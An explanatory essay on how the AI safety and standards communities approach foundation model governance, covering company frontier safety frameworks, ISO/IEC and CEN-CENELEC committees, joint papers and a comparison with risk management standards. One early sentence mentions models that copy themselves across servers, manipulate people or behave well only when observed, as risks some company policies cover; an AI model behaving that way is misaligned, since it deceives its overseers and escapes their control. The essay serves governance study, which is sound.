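# AI safety researchers and AI standards writers on foundation model governance: where they agree, where they differ and what they do together

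## Who are the AI safety and AI standards communities?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. European Union (EU) law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time and may have dangerous capabilities.

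Because many products build on one foundation model, a flaw in the model can spread to all of them. Roberts and Ziosi argue in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that prejudice in a language model can reach everyone who uses the model or builds on it, whereas the same prejudice in one company's recruitment software harms the people who apply to that company.

AI safety researchers worry most about catastrophic harm. They have written tests for dangerous abilities in foundation models and policies for what a company should do when a model has them. Standards writers produce formal documents that national delegations agree on by consensus, and they did so for shipping containers and electrical equipment long before AI. Both groups rely on risk management, in which an organisation identifies what could go wrong, judges how serious it is, reduces the risks it cannot accept and continues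 to monitor them. Someone also has to decide whether the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards, is acceptable.

### The AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, company teams, institutes and non-profits whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It has no membership list, so the best guide to its worries is what its members publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety policies of twelve companies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists three dangers as the most common among them:

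- a model helps someone to build a biological weapon;
- a model automates or strengthens cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure;
- a model does AI research at the level of a human expert, and so speeds up AI development itself.

Some of the policies also cover models that copy themselves across servers and earn money to keep running, models that manipulate people on a large scale, and models that behave well when observed while secretly pursuing other goals.

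Much of the community's technical work is on model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it has since superseded, helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

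A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Developers usually start from a threat, such as a biological attack, and work back to a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers set safeguards. They then evaluate their models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and restrict what users can do with the model. Many of these policies say the developer will stop if those protections are not ready.

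OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR read, sets specific thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development as well.

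METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared in September of that year. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have joined them since. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. All twelve included safeguards on deployment, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. These findings are at least partly out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and weakened its promise to pause, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

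The AI safety community also includes AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate advanced models and publish guidance and benchmarks. The UK has renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, issues technical reports. Roberts and Ziosi observe that such documents often work much like formal standards in practice, and that the bodies that publish them move faster and are closer to the AI companies than standards organisations are.

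### The standards community

The standards community consists of the experts, national bodies and organisations that draft, vote on and apply formal technical standards. "Standard" here has the narrow meaning that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) give it in their Guide 2. It is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, to achieve the best possible order in a given context.

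Some scholars prefer a wider definition that includes any rule from an expert body that people follow in practice. A good benchmark from an industry consortium would count as a standard under this definition but not under Guide 2, however many companies use it, because no recognised body has approved it through a consensus procedure. For the same reason, a frontier safety framework is not a standard under Guide 2.

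Bodies with such procedures are called standards development organisations. The three main international ones are ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The engineers' association IEEE also writes standards, and in Europe, CEN and CENELEC do most of the work on AI standards.

Two committees matter most for AI. The international one is SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. They approved its creation in 2017, and it first met in April 2018, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. SC 42 covers all of AI, from vocabulary and data quality to testing and management, and advises other ISO and IEC committees whose products contain AI. Roberts and Ziosi report that it has 45 participating countries and 25 observers.

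CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21, the European committee, in June 2021. Its main task is to write the standards that the European Commission has requested to support the EU's AI Act. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. These standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring or law enforcement, but not foundation models as such. For those, the Commission has endorsed a separate, voluntary Code of Practice, which is not a standard in the Guide 2 sense.

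The two committees cooperate, and Europe prefers to adopt an international standard where a suitable one exists. But the Commission found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's existing standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work, did not match the AI Act, so it asked for a new document. This became EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act.

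### From proposal to publication

Procedures differ between organisations, but the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes six broad stages that they all share. ISO sets out its version as follows.

1. **Proposal.** National standards bodies on the committee vote for three months on whether to begin. A simple majority of the participating members must agree, and at least five must support the work actively and nominate experts.
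2. **Drafting.** A working group of experts writes successive drafts until its members agree. They sit as independent experts, not as delegates of their countries.
3. **Committee.** The draft goes to the committee's participating members, who comment and vote. The committee may go through several drafts before it reaches consensus.
4. **Enquiry.** All of ISO's national members receive the text and have three months to vote and comment. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative.
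5. **Approval.** The members hold a final two-month yes-or-no vote under the same thresholds.
6. **Publication.** ISO's central secretariat publishes the standard.

If all 45 participating members of SC 42 voted, a draft would need 30 votes in favour. It could still fail with 30, because countries outside the committee also vote at the enquiry stage, and their objections count towards the one-quarter limit on votes against.

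Countries form their positions on draft standards domestically. In India, for example, a committee of the Bureau of Indian Standards "mirrors" SC 42, meaning it studies each draft and decides the national opinion on it. Developing a standard can take years. SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management standard for AI in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later. The finished standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in 2023.

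JTC 21 follows a similar route, and the need for consensus affects what a standard contains as well as how long it takes. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a guide to standard-setting under the AI Act, describe what can happen when one national body wants a clause stronger and another wants it weaker. The working group can look for a compromise, or it can reject one country's comment and risk a "no" from that country in the formal vote. It can also drop the contested material, which may leave a standard that no longer covers everything the Commission asked for.

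Under pressure to deliver, the European bodies have shortened this route for AI. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it passes the enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version.

Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, whatever its size, but in practice influence is less equal. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards, chosen for variety rather than to represent the field. Several said that large technology companies place experts in more than one national committee and so influence more than one vote. Interviewees also said that members from the Global South often abstain, and that small firms and civil society groups struggle to take part at all. One estimated that a newcomer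 needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

This is partly because CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft their standards, so an employer or a grant has to cover their time and travel. Some public-interest groups still take part. The consumer organisation ANEC, for example, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But confidentiality rules prevent JTC 21's experts from revealing the contents of a working draft, which makes the work hard to follow from outside. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

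### Why a voluntary document can bind

Nobody has to follow a standard merely because ISO has published it. Several mechanisms can nevertheless make it hard to ignore.

The most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is for a legislature or regulator to write it into its rules. Australia has done this for internet-connected consumer devices. Since 4 March 2026, manufacturers and suppliers have had to meet security requirements derived from a European standard, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. The EU uses a softer form, in which a company that follows an officially cited standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. EN 18286 gained that status in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company may still work from the legal text instead, but it then has to make its own case that it complies.

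Certification works through reputation. An outside body checks a company against the standard, and the company shows the certificate to its customers. Contracts can put more pressure on companies to follow the standard, since a large buyer may refuse to deal with suppliers that lack the certificate. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for foundation models as it has elsewhere. Customers for these models are spread over every sector, so few have the buying power to dictate terms. The models also change so often that a certificate for one might soon lose its value, and some interviewees thought certifying the organisation would make more sense.

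World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. Governments can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and they do use this exception.

So far these mechanisms have had modest effects on AI. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001 but that most international AI standards had few adopters. No public data show who has adopted which standard, so the interviewees' impressions are the best available evidence.

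### Standards that connect and standards that limit harm

How much pressure firms need to adopt a standard depends on its purpose. They tend to adopt interconnection standards, which make products work together, with little outside pressure. A railway, for example, cannot run its trains onto a neighbour's track if the gauges differ, so it gains from agreeing on one. Standard contracts work in a similar way, because they save both sides from bargaining from scratch.

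Other standards limit harm to people outside the transaction. A factory that installs a pollution filter, for example, pays for it, while most of the benefit goes to people who live downwind. A company that follows such a standard alone takes on a cost that its competitors avoid, so adoption usually depends on regulation, reputation or demanding customers. Roberts and Ziosi take the distinction from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who add the related problem of one country's laws affecting companies in another. A common international standard can ease that problem too.

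Most AI safety rules aim to limit harm. Different companies' language models do not need to fit together as two railways do, and there has been little demand for standards to make them compatible. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from formal standards work. This is partly because these companies have no tradition of such work and their products function without it.

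Frontier safety frameworks are only a partial counterexample. Companies began to publish them before any law required it, but each company wrote its own policy and could rewrite it, which is a much smaller concession than accepting a common rule. Outside pressure also came early, with the Seoul commitments of 2024, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Even so, METR found only twelve policies after twenty companies had made the Seoul commitments.

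### Loose groups with some shared members

Views differ within each community. In METR's comparison of twelve policies, NVIDIA's and Cohere's stress risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophe. Cohere's covers discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which many standards writers would see as their own subject. On the standards side, Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees disagreed over whether a technical committee should handle a question as value-laden as fairness.

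Some people and organisations belong to both communities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, runs the website that hosts the guide by Pouget and colleagues. One of the institute's policy researchers updated the guide in 2025 with Koen Holtman, a standards expert at the AI Standards Lab.

Formal links between the two communities are weaker. ISO lists the outside organisations that have a liaison with SC 42, which gives them access to its documents. The list includes MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI, but no AI safety institute. Institute staff could still be taking part through their national standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi examined the same relationships and judged the institutes' ties to the standards organisations to be weak.

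## What have the two communities done together since 2019?

Safety researchers moved first, when a few of them urged their colleagues to join standards committees. Since then, people from the two communities have shared conference panels, written papers together and taken some roles in each other's institutions. The effect of this work on the text of published standards is harder to trace.

### Early calls to join the committees

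Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) made an early and detailed case for taking part in developing standards. Cihon was then at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to human survival, funded the work.

Cihon feared that countries competing for AI companies would speed up development without strengthening oversight to match. He thought standards could help because bodies such as ISO already had procedures for getting rivals to agree and for spreading the resulting standards worldwide. If competing labs publicly committed to the same safety standard, each would know something about how the others worked, even if they published little of their research. Shared definitions and measurements could also make stronger agreements easier to reach later, as they had for nuclear test bans.

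He recognised that standards also make development more efficient, which could speed up a race between labs. But he saw little to gain from safety researchers staying away, because committees would write the standards with or without them.

Of the leading AI organisations, Cihon found only Google and Microsoft on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and none on the British equivalent. He also found few volunteers from these organisations working on IEEE's AI ethics standards, but his evidence for this was thin, since he had observed one working group and interviewed the chair of another. He wrote that a group needs technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of how the institutions work to influence a standard. AI researchers had the expertise and the money but lacked the other two.

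He described several ways in:

- **National committees.** In the United States, anyone whom the standards materially affect could join the national committee, for a fee of several hundred to several thousand dollars a year.
- **Working groups.** A national body could then appoint that person to the international group that writes the draft.
- **Liaison.** A multinational association could apply to SC 42 for liaison status. Liaisons cannot vote on final standards, but they can propose new ones, comment on drafts and nominate experts.
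- **Transfer.** A group could write a specification elsewhere and submit it to ISO afterwards, as Adobe did with the PDF format. Over a hundred standards had come through one such procedure.

Cihon also sketched two standards for others to write. One would require researchers to complete a checklist before starting a project, recording exactly what the system should do, how they had made it robust and how they would check it. In a later version, developers would sort projects into risk categories and apply set safeguards at each threshold. Outside bodies would certify them, perhaps with real-time monitoring of their use of large amounts of computing hardware. This design resembles the frontier safety frameworks that companies began to publish four years later. The main difference is that Cihon wanted a common rule with outside certification, whereas each company has written its own policy.

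The other standard would provide a consistent way to measure the capabilities of AI systems worldwide. He compared it to ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which support the Paris climate agreement without setting any country's target. He added that basic research on how to measure capability would have to come first.

Cihon made the same argument to a United Nations University audience that July, in *AI & Global Governance* (2019), and summarised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where people concerned about AI risk often post. The next major contribution was a 2022 post on the same forum by O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The group involved was still small; Leung and Anderljung had both commented on Cihon's paper before he published it.

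O'Keefe and colleagues mainly argued that legislators might overlook the best AI safety practices if nobody had turned them into standards by the time legislators wanted rules to cite. In their account, industry experts in the United States first settle on good practices through informal networks. A private standards organisation then turns some of these into standards, which a legislature or agency may later write into law. International bodies try to align the results across countries. Building the capacity to write standards takes years, so O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the work to start before researchers had solved the underlying safety problems.

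They also gave reasons that did not depend on legislation. A standard gives outsiders a minimum to judge a developer against, and it saves newcomers the effort of working out their own method. US law also gives genuine standard-setting special protection from antitrust claims, so setting standards together is a less risky way for competing labs to cooperate on safety.

The post acknowledged that industry employees hold many of the seats on standards committees, that the procedures are slow, and that a single standard can cost hundreds of dollars to read. O'Keefe and colleagues were unsure whether the existing organisations could handle transformative AI. In case they could not, the post proposed a new one that would publish its standards for free and update them very quickly. It would also state how much each standard reduced the worst risks, and forbid companies to conclude that a system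 was safe merely because they had completed a checklist.

Three years after Cihon's paper, they still suspected that few people on the committees shared their concerns. A reply to the post mentioned that Tony Barrett and colleagues were already trying to influence the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with guidance they had written on high-consequence AI risks. The framework is voluntary guidance from a government agency, so they were trying to shape a document similar to a standard from outside the formal committees.

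The EU's AI Act soon gave people a more practical reason to care about standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* (December 2022) explained how harmonised standards, which support EU legislation, turn sometimes vague legal requirements into concrete technical ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (April 2023) said the AI community was turning to standards next.

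### Can standards influence the companies at the front?

Cihon replied to the 2022 post and raised a difficulty with his own proposal. Standards usually spread good practice from the organisations that developed it to everyone else, so they raise the minimum but rarely influence the leaders. This matters for AI safety because a new danger is likely to appear first in the most advanced models. Cihon thought the difficulty could be overcome, but only if standards work was done differently from usual.

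Frontier safety frameworks have since emerged outside the formal standards bodies, which supports his view of where new safety methods come from. Any formal standard on capability thresholds would therefore be catching up with practice.

The objection is weaker when the aim is to hold companies to existing methods, because the leading companies do not all follow the same practice. METR found that most of their policies, but not all, include capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, so a standard that only copied the majority would still require more of the others. Companies can also back away from commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A standard would remain in place after one company changed its mind, but that company would need an outside reason, such as a law or a large customer, to keep following it.

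Cihon's objection therefore implies that standards are useful only for holding leading developers to what some of them already do, and that doing so depends heavily on law.

In his reply, he also suggested that someone regularly survey safety experts on which practices were mature enough to standardise. Labs could hire staff to follow the committees, as other large companies do, so that researchers would not have to give up much time. If a new standards body was needed, he suggested that the Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, might host it.

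### Three models for AI safety institutes

The UK and US governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023. The institutes seemed well suited to bring the two communities together because they employed technical experts, already worked with each other, and, as public bodies, could claim to represent the public interest. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sets out three models for their involvement in standards, each with a different group of countries. It rates each model on whether it could keep up with AI, whether others would accept its results, and how much technical expertise it could draw on.

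| Who would take part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

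The Seoul signatories, which include Japan, South Korea and the UK, are broadly aligned politically and could agree quickly. Their institutes would write standards for themselves and could later submit them to SC 42, much as Cihon had suggested for specifications written elsewhere. But most of the institutes had no mandate to write standards, so governments would have to give them that mandate and more staff. China and other excluded countries might also reject the results.

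Talks between the United States and China would involve the two countries with the strongest AI industries and would have the modest aim of establishing a basic level of safety and some mutual trust. China had no official safety institute at the time, but *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* identifies two bodies that did similar work, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The main obstacle was American suspicion of China's role in standards organisations. The talks would probably also be private, without industry, civil society or most countries.

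Working through SC 42 would be the easiest option to arrange, since the committee already exists, but it would give the institutes the smallest role. Each country has one national member in ISO, so an institute could only advise that member or have one of its staff nominated to a working group. The resulting standard would, however, carry the authority of a committee that includes countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia.

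These ratings are judgements, and the low score for SC 42's expertise seems too harsh. It reflects the national standards organisations, which are generalists, but working groups of nominated experts draft the standards. Institute staff could join those groups, as recommended in the model. The low score for speed is more justified, because ISO normally reviews a standard every five years. A committee may begin a review sooner, but AI models change within months.

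The models can also run in parallel, with the institutes keeping the tracks consistent. In 2024 this was still a proposal, and the institutes had taken little part in SC 42's work.

### The London summit of March 2025

In March 2025 representatives of the two communities met at the first global summit of the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative that promotes the use of AI standards. The summit, held in London and online on 17 and 18 March, devoted a whole day to foundation models. The Hub organised it with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together. According to the Hub's *Global Summit 2025*, the aim of the second day was to examine "opportunities for alignment and closer collaboration" between the AI safety and AI standardisation communities.

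Marta Ziosi of Oxford opened that day with research on how well standards work for large language models. A 45-minute panel then considered who should develop good practice for foundation models, and how the different organisations could work more closely. The speakers were:

- Ollie Ilott, director of the UK's AI Security Institute;
- Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' consortium;
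- Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks;
- Ravi Subramaniam of IEEE's standards association;
- Ana Alania of the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

This session most clearly put the two communities on one stage. Later that morning, the Korean AI safety institute and the Partnership on AI presented their work on foundation model safety. Another panel included Kit Kitamura of Japan's AI Safety Institute and Naying Hu of CAICT, the Chinese body that the 2024 paper had suggested as a counterpart to the institutes. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forum post, was also on the panel, along with Ziosi and Florian Ostmann, who had led the Hub's work. The Hub's programme does not list the panel's topic.

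In the afternoon the summit turned from catastrophic risk to other topics. One panel discussed how to measure the carbon emissions and water use of foundation models. Another discussed open models, whose developers publish the weights, and whether standards could settle the meaning of disputed terms such as "openness". The day ended with a session on assurance, which means checking AI systems and the organisations behind them. Catherine Vigneron of CEN-CENELEC and the head of the UK's national accreditation body both spoke in that session.

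The event only partly brought the two communities together. The senior officials of ISO and IEC spoke on the first day, on a panel with other leaders of standards organisations, so they did not share a stage with the safety institutes. No speaker directly represented a frontier developer, although such companies fund Meserole's organisation and Mattson also works at Google.

The AI Standards Hub posted recordings of both days, but its event page doesn't link to a joint statement or written conclusions. The clearest sign of further cooperation is a memo on safety frameworks and standards that came out seven months later, whose co-authors include three of the second day's speakers, Ziosi, Ostmann and Uzma Chaudhry.

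### Two documents from Oxford

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frontier safety frameworks with international standards on risk management. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the memo on 9 October 2025. It has 23 authors, and the file's title includes the phrase "post convening memo", which suggests that it grew out of a meeting.

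They had noticed that many recent proposals for managing frontier AI risks borrowed from both traditions without explaining how the two fitted together. One example is *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which combines the companies' methods with established risk management. They wrote the memo to make the relationship explicit and to advise whoever writes the next standards. They concluded that each tradition had something the other lacked.

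The author list is unusually mixed. Three authors, including James Gealy, work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and others come from the Safe AI Forum and the French safety centre CeSIA. On the standards side, Tom Lebrun is from the Standards Council of Canada, which represents the country in ISO, and Ostmann and Chaudhry are from the AI Standards Hub. Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons and Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab are also authors. No author listed an AI developer or a safety institute as an affiliation, so the organisations that write frontier safety frameworks and test the models had no direct part in the comparison.

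In February 2026, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues published a longer paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They present it as a further step in bringing risk management and AI safety practice together, and cite the memo as part of that work. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, in an order taken mainly from two ISO standards. For each stage, they listed unsolved problems and the people best placed to work on them.

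They sorted the problems into three types, depending on what stands in the way:

- researchers do not yet agree on the science or the technique;
- the practices of AI developers conflict with established risk management, or challenge it;
- people agree on what to do, but organisations do it badly or not at all.

This sorting is useful because each type of problem calls for different people. A standards committee can do little about a gap in the science, since it needs some agreement to write down. It can do more about a conflict between two ways of working, while poor implementation is more a matter for companies, auditors and regulators. Ziosi and her co-authors published the list as an agenda, without proposing solutions, and intend to keep an accompanying online repository up to date.

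The paper has 29 authors, seven of whom had also written the memo: Ziosi, Miro Plueckebaum, Gealy, Holtman, Peter Slattery, Patricia Paskov and Ranj Zuhdi. The two documents involved 45 people in total. The newcomers came from a wider range of safety organisations, such as Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. SaferAI again supplied three authors, and three listed the AI Standards Lab as an affiliation.

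However, the second paper had less involvement from formal standards organisations than the memo, and more of a lean towards safety research. Nobody from the Standards Council of Canada, the AI Standards Hub or MLCommons signed it, though some of its authors may sit on standards committees in their own right.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also draws on older industries. It assesses the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This differs from a joint paper because safety researchers used established risk management methods to judge AI companies without needing a standards committee to act first.

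### Who has a seat on the committees?

In 2019 Cihon urged the Partnership on AI, which was then developing best practices rather than formal standards, to become a liaison of SC 42. The Partnership and MLCommons are now both liaisons, so a group that has developed a benchmark has a recognised way to offer it to the committee. It is not known whether Cihon's paper influenced the decision.

The safety institutes have no liaison status, which is for multinational associations, so the roles of individual staff are a better guide to the institutes' involvement.

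On this evidence, the ties vary a good deal between countries. According to the speakers' biographies for the London summit, Tatjana Evas represented the EU AI Office, which does much of the work of a safety institute, in SC 42 and JTC 21. Sungpil Shin of the Korean institute had spent more than ten years developing international AI standards at a government-funded research centre. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, which has its own staff for international AI standards.

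The UK's institute is a leader in testing frontier models, and its director took part in the summit, but taking part in a summit is a much looser connection than a committee seat. Roberts and Ziosi's 2025 judgement that the institutes had weak ties to standards organisations therefore still seems fair in general, with the EU and South Korea as partial exceptions. These biographies date from about the same time as their study, so they are not evidence that the ties have grown stronger since.

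Individual safety researchers can also join a committee through their national body, as Cihon advised. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a standard these researchers have written, because JTC 21's working drafts are confidential. Their role is easier to see in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gave them a direct way to write rules for foundation models. Ziosi, for instance, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's provisions on identifying and assessing risks.

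### OpenAI's statement of June 2026

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards work, but in June 2026 the company said in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it takes part in SC 42.

Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have joined after the interviews or may play only a small part. The statement does not specify when OpenAI joined, how many experts it sends or which standards they work on. Companies cannot be members of SC 42, so OpenAI's staff presumably take part through a national body.

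OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to write open specifications that turn international standards and other established frameworks into practical criteria for assessment. Outside assessors could use these criteria to check models, infrastructure and applications from different companies. A business that built a product on someone else's model could more easily reuse the evidence from earlier checks instead of starting from nothing. If Appia succeeds, it could supply some of the detail that general standards leave out. It resembles the faster, more open body that O'Keefe and colleagues had asked for, but its scope is much broader, since they wanted an organisation devoted to the dangers of transformative AI.

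OpenAI also said that it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and a NIST-led consortium on AI, and that it works with groups on internet protocols, online authentication and labelling where digital content comes from. Much of the work on protocols and labelling is about interconnection, while the work at SC 42 and Appia is closer to standards that limit harm.

OpenAI says its safety-testing partnerships with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute led to concrete improvements in its systems. It wants national institutes to develop shared methods and accept each other's evidence. This would give the institutes a larger role in preparing standards, much as the 2024 paper proposed, but it is up to governments to carry it out.

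The statement commits OpenAI to little. OpenAI describes its goals and the groups it belongs to, but does not promise to adopt any particular standard or to have its models certified. It also sets no date for Appia's first specification and does not promise that outside assessors will check its models against it.

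## How do company safety frameworks compare with risk management standards?

Frontier safety frameworks and risk management standards cover much of the same work, although different people wrote them. Ziosi and colleagues compared the two stage by stage in their October 2025 memo. They picked the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were among the longest established, and set them mainly beside four documents:

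- ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management;
- ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI;
- ISO/IEC Guide 51, on how to include safety in standards;
- ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices.

They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of what it covers.

In the standards, an organisation sets up a management system, which settles who is responsible for risk, what resources they have and how the organisation will review its work. Within that system, staff go through four steps:

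1. **Identification.** They find, recognise and describe the risks.
2. **Analysis.** They study each risk and estimate how large it is.
3. **Evaluation.** They compare that estimate with the organisation's risk criteria, meaning its terms of reference for judging how significant a risk is and whether to accept it.
4. **Treatment.** They reduce the risks that are too high and check what remains.

Companies have since rewritten several frameworks, so some of the memo's findings need updating. Anthropic changed its policy the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions set capability levels and the safeguards each required, known as AI Safety Levels. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the overall risk from its models, and on a roadmap of public safety goals.

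The memo covers version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 (2026) has stages much like ISO's: risk identification, assessment of the risk before safeguards, mitigation, assessment of the residual risk, and a decision on whether to accept it. OpenAI has changed less. The memo covers its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach, while publishing a second framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

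### What both include

The frameworks and the standards share the same outline. In both, someone in the organisation is responsible for risk. Staff assess the risk before anyone decides what to do about it, then put safeguards in place, and the organisation reviews its approach from time to time.

METR compared twelve company safety frameworks. All twelve included some form of accountability and a provision for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, and nine specified when or how often the company would run its tests.

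ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 place ultimate responsibility with top management, so that the people who set a company's priorities also know its risks. The frameworks in the memo usually assigned the daily work to a specific person or group and sent major decisions higher up. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether certain safeguards were sufficient. They then shared their plans with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decisions.

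This agreement is fairly undemanding, because a company can meet the shared requirements with a short document. Most of the differences are in how much each stage requires.

### Responsibility, resources and outside checks

The standards separate managing risk from overseeing how others manage it. Some company frameworks combine the two. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, approved decisions to train or deploy models and also oversaw whether the company followed its policy. OpenAI's framework separates them more clearly, because a board committee can review leadership's decisions and the board can reverse them.

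Companies have little guidance on how to divide management and oversight roles. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell frontier AI, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop it alongside many other products, so the same arrangement may not suit them all. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a future standard keep the two roles separate but let companies adapt them to their own structure.

They also want companies to commit enough resources to the work. The standards stress this, but most of the frameworks were vague about it or did not mention it. An officer without staff or a budget could not run the tests a company promises in its framework.

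The frameworks include two things that the standards lack or rarely include. One is a way to report serious incidents. Microsoft's and Anthropic's frameworks have this, but ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover it. The other is testing by outsiders. OpenAI's framework, for instance, provides for third parties to evaluate its models and try to defeat its safeguards.

However, outside testing is often optional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI promises it only where the company considers it necessary and good testers are available. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies specify in advance what would trigger outside involvement and how extensive it would be.

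Anthropic has since moved in that direction. It aims to have independent experts review its Risk Reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers, though Anthropic still proposes them, according to the company's log of changes.

Under the standards, reviewing a system also involves more than revising a document, because an organisation should continually improve how suitable, adequate and effective the system is. A company could update its framework every year without checking whether the previous version worked. Anthropic's roadmap partly addresses this because the company promises to grade its progress publicly, though it describes the goals as ambitions rather than firm commitments.

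### Finding the risks

ISO 31000 describes what an organisation should consider when it looks for risks, such as the sources of risk, the events that could follow, the people those events could affect and the limits of what the organisation knows. It does not list specific risks, whereas most company safety frameworks start with a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. People disagree about what belongs on that list.

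A list of known dangers lets staff build detailed tests for each one and lets outsiders see what the company has promised to examine. However, a new kind of danger may get no attention until it has caused harm. Open-ended identification should catch more of these, but only if staff have a method for finding them.

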